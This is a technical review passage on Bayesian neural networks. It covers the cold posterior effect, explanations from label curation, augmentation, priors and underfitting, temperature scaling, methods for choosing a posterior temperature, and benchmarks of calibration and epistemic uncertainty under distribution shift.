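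Strictly, the likelihood should include the discarded examples. Standard training omits them, which removes the penalty on weight settings that predict agreement too often. In simulations with the full likelihood, T = 1 was best, as expected. Temperatures below one did better only when Aitchison left the discarded examples out of both training and testing and used the single-person probability for both, as benchmark experiments do. The best T was then roughly 1/S. Part of the benefit comes from the test set. For an email on which all three people agreed, the probability of "spam" is 0.729/0.730, or 99.9%, so a model that predicts 90% is too cautious and gets a lower score.

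Aitchison's most direct evidence comes from Galaxy Zoo, in which about 50 volunteers classified each image of a galaxy. One dataset contained 12,500 images chosen at random, and another contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. As the temperature fell, test error and log loss changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images, but by only about 20% on the random ones. Aitchison attributes the effect that remained without curation to other causes, such as sampling noise.

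Two other experiments fit the theory but are weaker evidence for curation in particular. Adding wrong labels to CIFAR-10 weakened the effect and eventually reversed it, which any account based on low label noise would predict. Training on about 50 human labels per image almost eliminated the effect. As Aitchison acknowledges, 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much like setting T to 1/50. An explanation based on underfitting would predict the same result.

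Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) object in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that requiring labellers to agree unanimously is the most extreme form of curation. Real datasets allow some disagreement, so the effect should be weaker. The HMC results are a bigger problem for the curation explanation. CIFAR-10 has the same clean labels with and without augmentation, but the large effect appeared only with augmentation, so clean labels alone cannot produce it for that network and prior.

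### Augmentation spreads one label over many images

Augmentation changes what the sampler treats as data. For CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues flipped each image at random, added a border of four pixels and cropped the result back to its original size at a random position. This gives 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 possible versions. Each training step uses one version, so with K versions per image the log-likelihood is, on average over steps,

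Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ log p(yᵢ | xᵢₖ, w)

where xᵢₖ is version k of image i. Each version counts as only 1/K of an observation. If the network treated the versions as unrelated images, one would need T = 1/162 to make each of them count as a full observation. If it gave all of them the same prediction, the sum would equal the ordinary log-likelihood and augmentation would not weaken it at all. Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes, so the effective number of examples depends on how similarly the network treats different versions of an image.

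Kapoor and colleagues' central argument is that augmentation softens the likelihood and leaves the model too unsure of its training labels, and that cooling restores the confidence that clean labels justify. This combines the label-noise and augmentation explanations, and it accounts for the HMC results better than an explanation based on clean labels alone.

The averaged log-likelihood is also not a proper likelihood, because the class probabilities it implies may not add up to one. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.5 for its mirror image, with "dog" as the only other class. Averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating gives 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", a total of 0.89. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.70 and 0.30, which add up to one.

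Seth Nabarro and coauthors made the likelihood valid by averaging the probabilities across the augmented versions of each image. If the improper likelihood were the only cause, this should have removed the effect, but according to Kapoor and colleagues, the effect still appeared with augmentation and not without it. One possible reason is that each image still has only one label for its 162 versions, and the likelihood can be high without a confident prediction on every version, so the prior may still dominate on many of them. This explanation is a guess, but the result remains the best evidence that augmentation does more than make the likelihood improper.

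Augmentation can't explain every case either. Noci and colleagues concluded that it accounts for the effect on CIFAR-10 but not on IMDB, where the text wasn't augmented. Kapoor and colleagues reply that experiments with HMC showed no effect on IMDB. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports a clearer exception from reinforcement learning. Its agents learned to play MinAtar, a set of simplified video games, by sampling from a posterior over the network that predicts future reward. Across five temperatures and 50 random seeds, agents with colder posteriors clearly tended to score higher. The agents generated their own data by playing, so nobody had curated it.

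### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that a poor prior caused the effect. When they drew weights for ResNet-20 from their standard normal prior, a typical draw favoured the same few classes for nearly every CIFAR-10 image, which is not a reasonable prior belief about a classifier. They also found that the best temperature fell as they made simple networks deeper or wider, as one would expect if the prior's influence grew with the number of weights.

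If the prior is at fault, a better prior should move the best temperature back towards one. Vincent Fortuin and coauthors tried priors with heavier tails, which allow occasional large weights, and Arbel and colleagues report that these reduced the effect. Kapoor and colleagues, however, point out that the effect on clothing images without augmentation was only about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy to begin with, and that neither heavy-tailed nor correlated priors removed it for convolutional networks trained with augmentation.

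HMC results also give little support to this explanation. On IMDB, accuracy was 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.6% with a normal prior. Performance was good over a wide range of prior variances. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights implies confident predictions and that the data do little to change this. Individual samples are then often overconfident, but they make different mistakes, so their average can still be well calibrated.

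A more promising kind of prior acts directly on the predictions. Kapoor and colleagues use a "noisy Dirichlet" model, which they say can be viewed as a prior that depends on the inputs. In the earlier example with 100 classes and no tempering, one label raised the expected probability of its class to only about 2%. The same label raises it to 50.5% if every class starts with 0.01 of an observation instead of one. This prior favours predictions near certainty, which is the reverse of label smoothing.

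In practice, Kapoor and colleagues approximate the Dirichlet distribution with a lognormal one. They report that the model matches or exceeds tempering on image classification, and that it was the first to remove the cold posterior effect with data augmentation. This supports the view that the standard model requires too little confidence. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the same correction would help whether the problem came from curation, augmentation or the prior on the weights. As with label smoothing, the influence of the Dirichlet prior does not fade as the dataset grows.

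### Underfitting at T = 1

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis that includes a paper by Zhang and colleagues, examines what these causes have in common and shows that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the T = 1 posterior underfits, meaning that it could fit the training data better without making worse predictions on new data. In the regression example, cooling helps when the model assumes ten times too much noise, which causes underfitting, but not when it assumes ten times too little.

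A rough calculation shows how a large network can underfit at T = 1. When the loss is quadratic, each direction in weight space that the data determine well adds an average of T/2 to the total training loss of sampled weights. With 10,000 such directions and 50,000 examples, the mean loss per example for a typical sample exceeds the minimum by 0.1 at T = 1 and by 0.01 at T = 0.1. Averaging predictions over samples removes some of this excess loss, but not necessarily all.

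Underfitting is more a description of the problem than an explanation. Cooling makes a posterior fit its training data more closely almost by construction, so if cooling improves predictions on new data, the posterior had room to fit more closely. The useful finding is that knowing a model is misspecified is not enough to determine whether to raise or lower T, though comparing training and test loss might be.

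The thesis also argues that tempered posteriors with T below one are proper Bayesian posteriors, with a different likelihood and a different prior. This may seem to contradict the earlier argument about the missing normaliser S(w), but that argument kept the prior fixed. If the prior can change too, the factor has somewhere to go:

p(w) Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)^(1/T) = [p(w) Πᵢ Sᵢ(w)] × Πᵢ softmax(zᵢ/T) at label yᵢ

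where zᵢ and Sᵢ(w) are the logits and the normaliser for example i. The last factor is the likelihood of a network with rescaled logits, and the bracket acts as its prior. For the spam filter with four emails and T = 1/2, the pieces are as follows.

| Weight w | Original prior | Prior in brackets | Likelihood, rescaled logits | Tempered posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.0625 | 0.32 |
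| 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.0729 | 0.46 |
| 2.20 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.0118 | 0.22 |

The new prior strongly favours w = 2.20, the setting with the most confident predictions. It depends on the emails but not on their labels. With 40 emails instead of four, it would give that setting a prior probability above 99.99%. So the claim is correct, but few people would choose this prior deliberately.

Accepting this prior also means predicting with the rescaled logits, which raises the probability that the next email is spam from 0.70 to 0.79.

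### A comparison of seven inference methods

Most users of Bayesian networks can afford neither HMC nor long Langevin runs, and their approximations may create a cold posterior effect of their own. Odgers and colleagues proved that this can happen with mean-field methods. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared seven practical methods without augmentation, so that it could not confuse the results:

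- Bayes by Backprop and IVON, which are both mean-field methods;
- a Laplace approximation that treats the network as linear in its weights;
- two particle methods, which train several networks at once and push their weights apart;
- function-space versions of both particle methods, which push the networks' outputs apart instead.

They combined these with normal, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, except where the Laplace method's software did not support a prior. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and FashionMNIST. They cooled the whole posterior from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷ and ran each combination with three random seeds.

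For a given method and dataset, accuracy varied with temperature in nearly the same way under all four priors, although the priors' tails differ greatly. The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of prior. The two mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation was sensitive to temperature in a less consistent way. The particle methods were fairly stable, though their function-space versions were slightly more sensitive.

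The mean-field methods were also the least accurate, even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation did well on log loss but poorly on ECE. The particle methods often matched or exceeded SGD, and Cheng and colleagues recommend trying one of them at a low temperature first. IVON's poor results are surprising, since its developers had reported good results at T = 1. The two studies used different training settings, so a method's best temperature may depend on how well it is tuned.

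The stability of the particle methods does not show that the T = 1 posterior predicts well. The force between particles weakens quickly with distance, so if the networks' weights are far apart, it almost disappears and each network settles at a peak of the posterior. Cooling does not move the peaks, so temperature then has little effect. A handful of particles may therefore behave like an ordinary ensemble at any T.

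Cheng and colleagues acknowledge limits to their experiments. They used only simple priors on individual weights, with fixed widths, so priors designed for an architecture or for functions might matter more. Their tuning budget was small. They also chose learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, which can favour settings that give poor predicted probabilities, and they blame this for a spike in the Laplace method's log loss. Fortuin, a co-author, had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors helped with Langevin-type sampling but made little difference to mean-field inference, so a crude approximation may hide the effect of a better prior.

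### Separating the explanations

Most of these explanations are compatible. Clean labels, augmentation and a prior that expects unconfident predictions can all make a model underfit by leaving it less sure of its training labels than it should be. Inaccurate inference is a separate problem, because the sampled distribution then differs from the model's posterior. Its effect can add to that of the other causes, which is probably why the best temperature varies so much between studies.

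The strongest versions of the claims conflict. Clean labels alone do not appear to be sufficient, since cooling did not help in the HMC experiments without augmentation. Augmentation does not appear to be necessary either, because cooling helps in Gaussian-process regression when the noise is overestimated.

An experiment could separate the causes by running HMC with a fixed set of K augmented versions of each image. The experimenter would vary K and the share of wrong labels, and find the best temperature for each combination. Izmailov and colleagues left augmentation out partly because random changes to the images make the posterior density random, which a fixed set would avoid.

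| Explanation | Prediction for accurate HMC |
|---|---|
| Clean labels alone | Best T is below 1 even at K = 1, and rises as wrong labels are added |
| Augmentation | Best T is near 1 at K = 1, and falls as K grows |
| Poor prior on the weights | Best T moves towards 1 at every K under a better prior |
| Inaccurate inference alone | Best T is near 1 in every condition |

Recording the training loss would also test the underfitting account, which predicts a best temperature below one only where the T = 1 posterior underfits. The main obstacle is computing time. With eight versions of each image, every gradient step would take eight times as long, and ResNet-20 already needed the equivalent of 60 million passes at a single temperature. The grid would be feasible only for a much smaller network, and Wenzel and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in smaller networks.

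## Judging calibration and uncertainty

Even if researchers could average a classifier's predictions over its exact posterior at T = 1, the resulting probabilities could be badly calibrated. Bayes's rule guarantees calibration only on average over datasets generated from the model's own prior and likelihood, and real data are not generated that way.

### What exact inference guarantees

The guarantee describes an imaginary experiment in which we repeatedly draw a weight setting from the prior, use it to generate a dataset, and compute the posterior. For each dataset, the posterior is the distribution of the setting that produced it, so a region with 90% posterior probability contains that setting in 90% of repetitions. If we run this experiment with the spam filter and keep only the runs in which three of the four emails are spam, the fifth email is spam 68% of the time, matching the posterior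 predictive probability.

That 68% is an average over runs with different weights. The fifth email is spam in 50% of the runs with w = 0 and in 90% of the runs with w = 2.20. A real inbox has one spam rate, and the guarantee does not hold for that rate alone.

Intervals for an unknown quantity behave in the same way. In the earlier example of four measurements with a standard normal prior, the 90% posterior interval contains the true value in 90% of repetitions when true values are drawn from the prior. Coverage is 93% when the true value is 0 but only 63% when it is 3, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. Values near 3 are so rare under this prior that they hardly lower the average. Hardly anyone believes the prior used for a neural network, so correct average coverage under that prior gives little reason to trust the network's intervals.

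Even the average guarantee no longer holds when the likelihood is wrong. Suppose an analyst estimates a mean with a flat prior and assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The posterior is half as wide as it should be, and the 90% interval covers the true mean 59% of the time, regardless of the number of observations. Raising T to 4 doubles the width and restores 90% coverage. Misspecification commonly makes intervals too narrow, as Sugasawa notes in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026).

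Lowering T to 1/4 also cuts coverage to 59% when the assumed variance is right. A temperature that improves a classifier's predictions may therefore leave its distribution over weights too narrow.

### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The most popular way to fix miscalibrated probabilities is temperature scaling, which doesn't change the trained network's weights. The developer divides every logit by a single number T, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the top class has a probability of 0.982. Dividing by T = 2 halves the difference and lowers the probability to 0.881.

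Suppose a two-class network produces a gap of 4 between its logits on each of 100 calibration examples and is right on 88 of them. The cross-entropy is lowest when the stated probability is 0.88, which requires a temperature T of about 2.0. Raising T from 1 to this value lowers the cross-entropy from 0.498 to 0.367. Dividing the logits by a positive T doesn't change which one is largest, so the network still gets 88 right.

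Mattei and Loureiro prove that the cross-entropy is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum if the network misclassifies at least one calibration example, which makes the search for T easy. If the network makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fitted probabilities approach certainty. A network may classify a small calibration set perfectly by luck, so they suggest forbidding T below 1 or regularising the fit slightly.

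They also show that raising the temperature T makes each prediction more spread out by nearly any reasonable measure, including entropy. If the original prediction has a single most probable class, the rescaled prediction is the closest to the original, by KL(new ‖ original), among all predictions with the same entropy as the rescaled one. Among methods that apply one linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the predicted class. Matrix scaling, for instance, multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class. With 1,000 classes, it has about a million parameters to fit, and it can lower accuracy.

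Raising the temperature T spreads out each prediction but can make the class proportions across a dataset less even. When a language model applies the temperature one token at a time, a higher T can also make whole texts less varied. In Mattei and Loureiro's example with two binary tokens, raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.053. This happens because the more common first token leads to an unpredictable second token, and raising T makes that first token less common.

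A posterior temperature acts earlier, on the weights, before the forecasts are averaged. The table shows the effect of each kind of temperature on the spam filter. Logit scaling also works on probabilities, since their logarithms can replace the logits, so the last column shows the result of rescaling the averaged forecast of 0.68.

| T | Forecast from the tempered posterior | Forecast at T = 1, rescaled by a logit temperature |
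|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| → ∞ | 0.66 | 0.50 |

At any posterior temperature, the forecast is a weighted average of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, so it stays between 0.50 and 0.90. A logit temperature can move it anywhere between one half and certainty, so it is better for correcting overconfidence that is similar on all inputs. But it gives the same probability to all inputs with the same logits, so a photograph unlike anything in the training set also gets 0.881 if its logit gap is 4.

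### Ways to choose a posterior temperature

Methods for choosing a posterior temperature have different targets, so they can give different answers on the same data.

The simplest way to choose a temperature T is to sample the posterior at several temperatures and keep the one with the lowest log loss on held-out labels. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) propose a shortcut. They train one network by maximum likelihood, fitting its weights and a temperature on its outputs together, and then sample the posterior once at that temperature. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, finding T took 35 minutes and sampling took 327, whereas a grid of ten temperatures would take 3,270. With data augmentation, both the shortcut and the grid search reached 92.8% test accuracy, compared with 88.4% at T = 1. Their theory covers only linear regression.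 Unlike Izmailov and colleagues, they also found a small benefit from cooling without augmentation (89.9% against 89.1%).

**SafeBayes**, Peter Grünwald's algorithm for choosing T, goes through the data in order. For each candidate T, it adds up the expected loss on each observation of a single draw from the posterior given the earlier observations, then selects the T with the lowest total. The aim is to make the posterior of a misspecified model concentrate on the best single parameter value, which can require a T above 1. Ng and colleagues object that concentration can hurt prediction, as in the earlier example of the spam filter with a true rate of 60%.

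**Information matching.** For a correct model, the curvature of the expected loss equals the variance of the loss gradient, as the analysis of gradient noise showed. Information matching chooses the T that restores this equality when the model is wrong. In the example with the wrong noise variance, the curvature is 1 and the gradient variance is 4, so T is 4. The calculation takes little compute, but Sugasawa points out that it relies on large-sample quantities and does not directly account for the prior.

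**Coverage.** Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin's method, generalised posterior calibration, tests the intervals directly:

1. Create many new datasets by resampling the original one with replacement.
2. Compute the posterior for each new dataset at a candidate T.
3. Count how many of the 90% intervals contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown true value.
4. Raise T if the count is below 90%, lower it if the count is above, and repeat.

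Setting T by resampling the data took a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 posterior fits, depending on the problem, in the experiments in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (Tanaka, 2026). Sugasawa reduces the number of fits by giving observations random weights instead of resampling them, so that one set of posterior draws can be reused for many datasets. Tanaka's alternative usually needs only two fits. It estimates how much the posterior mean of one chosen quantity would vary between datasets, then sets T so that the posterior variance of that quantity matches the estimate. Its 95% intervals generally contained the true value close to 95% of the time, although coverage was too low in some quantile regressions.

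A **posterior predictive check** simulates new data from the fitted model and tests whether the real data look unusual in comparison. Schyan Zafar and Geoff Nicholls proposed using the highest T that passes. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proves that this rule can fail completely. For linear regression with known noise variance and a flat prior, the check gives the same result at every T. Tempering changes how far the sampled coefficients lie from the least-squares fit, but the check measures each simulated dataset against the coefficients that generated it, so the change cancels out.

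Le shows that, with unknown variance and the standard uninformative prior, the check depends on T, the number of observations and the number of coefficients, but not on the data. The data therefore have no effect on which T the rule selects. In simulations with 80 observations, the rule gave T = 10. The resulting 90% prediction intervals covered 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at T = 1. The theorem does not cover informative priors or other likelihoods, so it does not establish how well the rule works in the application Zafar and Nicholls studied, a model of how word meanings change.

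### Prediction and inference favour different temperatures

Lee and colleagues score T in two ways on the same held-out observations. To choose T for prediction, they multiply each observation's individual predictive probability. To choose T for estimating parameters, they use the joint probability of all the observations. With many held-out observations, this second score depends on the posterior density at the best parameter value. As in the coin example, only the joint probability is sensitive to the posterior's spread.

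A formula from singular learning theory, which Ng and colleagues apply to this problem, shows why the one-at-a-time score can be nearly flat. With n training examples, the expected held-out loss of the posterior predictive exceeds that of the best single weight setting by about

[T(λ − ν) + ν] / n

Here λ is the learning coefficient described earlier, and ν reflects how much the log-likelihoods of the examples vary over the posterior. For a correct model with d parameters that meets the usual regularity conditions, λ and ν both equal d/2, so T drops out. For neural networks, nobody knows how ν depends on T.

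Ng and colleagues attribute the opposite recommendations about temperature to different goals and data. Researchers who study Bayesian neural networks often favour T below 1. They use large, nearly noiseless datasets and judge the averaged predictions. Those who study generalised Bayes use classical models on smaller, noisier datasets, care about intervals and robustness, and often favour T above 1. Even within deep learning, the best temperature depends on the score used. Ng and colleagues cite experiments by Vincent Fortuin and coauthors in which warmer posteriors tended to have lower calibration error, while the best temperature for detecting unfamiliar inputs followed no general trend.

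Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, found a similar conflict. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets, fitted a Laplace approximation around each network, and varied the temperature. The coldest posteriors, which are almost the same as the trained network alone, nearly always had the best accuracy. The best temperature for log loss was below, at or above 1, depending on the dataset. On every dataset except FashionMNIST, lowering the ECE also lowered accuracy.

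This trade-off comes from using posterior spread to reduce confidence. Dividing the logits by a temperature can instead lower the ECE without changing any predicted class. The trade-off may also depend on the Laplace approximation, since Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved both accuracy and ECE when they sampled the posterior. The evidence suggests that a temperature chosen for one score needs a separate test on any other.

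### One temperature for many parameters

Even when the only goal is correct intervals for the parameters, one temperature may not be enough. In large samples, the posterior covariance at temperature T is TJ⁻¹/n, where J is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss. The estimate varies between datasets with covariance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, where K is the covariance of the loss gradient for single observations. A single temperature can therefore make the two covariances equal only if K is proportional to J (Tamano and Tomo, 2025, *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*).

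Suppose an analyst estimates the means of two groups of equal size and assumes a noise variance of 1 in both. The true variances are 4 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The table gives the coverage of 90% intervals under a flat prior.

| T | Coverage, group A | Coverage, group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 90% | 61% |
| 1 | 59% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 2.4 | 80% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | nearly 100% | 95% |

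Group A needs T = 4 and group B needs T = 0.25. When there are several parameters, Sugasawa's method targets their average coverage, so here it would give a T near 2.4, and neither interval would be right. Sugasawa acknowledges this limit. Tanaka instead chooses T for one quantity that the analyst names in advance, and the result applies only to that quantity.

Tamano and Tomo correct the covariance of the posterior draws at any T by stretching the draws around their centre with a matrix estimated from the data. In a regression with clustered observations, this kept coverage stable as T varied over orders of magnitude. Their theory assumes a fixed number of parameters and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around a single solution, so it does not cover networks with more weights than examples. Predictions from such networks can have the same problem as the two groups, because the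 mean-field approximation can be too uncertain on familiar inputs and too certain on unfamiliar ones.

### Calibrated forecasts with little information

A classifier that always predicts the base rate is calibrated but useless. If 60% of emails are spam, its log loss is 0.673. A second classifier sorts the emails into two equal groups and outputs a spam probability of 0.90 for one and 0.30 for the other, matching the groups' true spam rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is lower, at 0.468, and it helps people sort their mail.

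A method that leaves out epistemic uncertainty can also get better calibration scores. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares a single network with ensembles on tables of numerical data. BatchEnsemble needs fewer resources than an ordinary ensemble because its members share most of their weights. On California housing data, the single network had the best calibration scores. The ensembles estimated similar noise but added epistemic uncertainty, which raised their calibration error. After a shift in the data, the single network was still the best calibrated by these scores, but an ensemble of separately trained networks had the best log loss.

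Log loss penalises the base-rate classifier, but on single labels it barely tests epistemic uncertainty. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin known to be fair with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For both coins, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5, so no score on that toss can separate the two forecasts. The chance that the next two tosses are both heads is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. Someone paid for each head should toss the unknown coin first, then keep it if it lands heads or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails, but a forecast for one toss gives no reason to start with the unknown coin.

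Osband and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. Randomly generated networks assign each point in a plane to one of two classes, and each method trains on some of these labels. The last two columns of the table give the KL divergence of the true label probabilities from the forecast, first for one test label and then for ten test labels together.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels |
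|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network predicts the ten labels independently, so its loss on them is roughly ten times its loss on one label. The ordinary ensemble and Bayes by Backprop are hardly better. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, to stand in for a draw from the prior, cuts the ten-label loss by about a quarter and leaves the one-label loss unchanged.

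In a task where each method had to try actions to learn their rewards, performance was highly correlated with the ten-label loss but not significantly with the one-label loss. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also reports a high correlation between the quality of joint predictions and the quality of decisions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) obtained better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using a model less than twice the size of one member.

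The benchmark is easy for Bayesian methods because the networks that generate the labels resemble those that learn from them. The failure of two popular methods to improve on a single network is therefore more informative than the success of Langevin sampling.

### Tests with repeated labels and added data

Joint predictions can also separate noise from ignorance during training. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) trains a model on two independent answers for each input and measures the correlation the model predicts between them. Since the real answers are independent once the input is known, any predicted correlation must come from the model's ignorance. In a one-dimensional regression, the correlation was large only outside the range of the training data, and noisier data did not raise it. With one answer per input, the model's predictions could not separate noise from ignorance.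 A posterior trained on one answer per input still gives estimates of both, but the split depends on the assumptions in its prior and likelihood.

Epistemic uncertainty has no ground-truth labels, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out, so researchers instead check whether it falls as the training set grows and rises outside the training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) checks both on two-class problems. On familiar test points, the average uncertainty fell or stayed constant with more data for every method except evidential deep learning, where it rose. On points outside the training distribution, all the other deep learning methods gave an uncertainty of about zero at every training size. A method can therefore behave correctly on familiar inputs and still give no warning on unfamiliar ones, where a warning would be most useful.

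### Benchmarks on shifted data

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compares nine Bayesian and averaging methods for classifying four-second windows of brain and muscle recordings from rodents as wake or one of two kinds of sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice. The shifted data came from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories and from rats. The table gives the log loss for two network designs, with the shifted figures averaged over five groups of animals. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training.

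| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| With logit temperature | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.157 | 0.396 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.161 | 0.423 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.172 | 0.390 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.152 | 0.362 | 0.143 | 0.375 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.137 | 0.361 |
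| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.141 | 0.347 |
| Ten SWAG distributions | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.136 | 0.352 |

On shifted data, the ensemble had the lowest log loss for both designs, and a logit temperature achieved only a fraction of the ensemble's improvement. The Laplace approximation left the results unchanged to three decimal places, probably because the training recordings' more than three million labelled windows leave the last layer's weights with almost no posterior spread. Mean-field inference was worse than a single network on familiar data but better on shifted data, so it would have been rejected if tested only on familiar data.

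Better probabilities did not help with every use of uncertainty. Sørensen and colleagues also used prediction entropy to pick out recordings from the shifted groups. For U-Sleep, the score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.72 with a single network to 0.83 with the best averaging methods. But when they used entropy to find windows on which two human experts disagreed, all methods scored between 0.71 and 0.77, with no consistent gain from averaging. Splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not help either. The shifted groups were small and differed from the training data in several ways at once, so the study cannot separate the effects of laboratory, genotype and species.

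Ensembles also did best in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), which tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed with one another, and it gained little over a single network. Even the ensemble was far from reliable on the most strongly corrupted images, with an accuracy of 57.5% and an ECE of 0.206. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls ensembles the de facto standard but notes that their advantage narrows when developers calibrate the individual members. These results don't make ensembles more Bayesian, since an ensemble had also done better on corrupted images than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which was much closer to the true posterior.

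Rankings are less stable when training data are scarce. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on random subsets of five regression datasets, using 50 subsets of each size. On artificial data, an ensemble beat dropout (which switches off random units during prediction) with 30 training examples and lost to it with 50 or more. On data about the energy efficiency of buildings, dropout was ahead with 50 examples and the ensemble with 200. Measured coverage also varied between training sets. With 50 training examples, the coverage of 90% intervals had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for dropout and 17 for SWAG, so a good result from a single training set is weak evidence.

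### Checks for a claim of Bayesian reliability

When a paper describes a loss as Bayesian and its outputs as reliable for that reason, a reader can ask these questions:

1. **Is there a genuine likelihood?** If the implied label probabilities do not add up to one at every weight setting, T = 1 has no special status.
2. **What is T in the code?** Averaging the loss instead of summing it, adding the full KL term to every minibatch, or counting answers instead of tokens can change T by a factor of hundreds or thousands.
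3. **What is the distribution over?** A distribution over features, class probabilities or generated answers does not describe uncertainty about the weights.
4. **How close is the approximation to the posterior?** Good evidence includes a comparison with a more exact sampler, or a test on simulated data with a known answer. High accuracy is not enough.
5. **How did the authors choose the temperature?** A value tuned for held-out log loss does not justify intervals for parameters, and the examples used for tuning cannot also serve as the test.
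6. **Are the baselines strong?** The comparison should include a single network with a fitted logit temperature and an ensemble that uses similar computation.
7. **Does the paper report log loss or the Brier score as well as ECE?** The results should also cover several random seeds and, when data are scarce, several training sets.
8. **Does the epistemic uncertainty behave as it should?** It should fall as relevant data accumulate, rise on unfamiliar inputs and improve joint predictions.
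9. **Do the tests match the intended use?** The test data should include the shifts that users will meet, and the tested model should be the finished one, since fine-tuning can damage the calibration of a language model.
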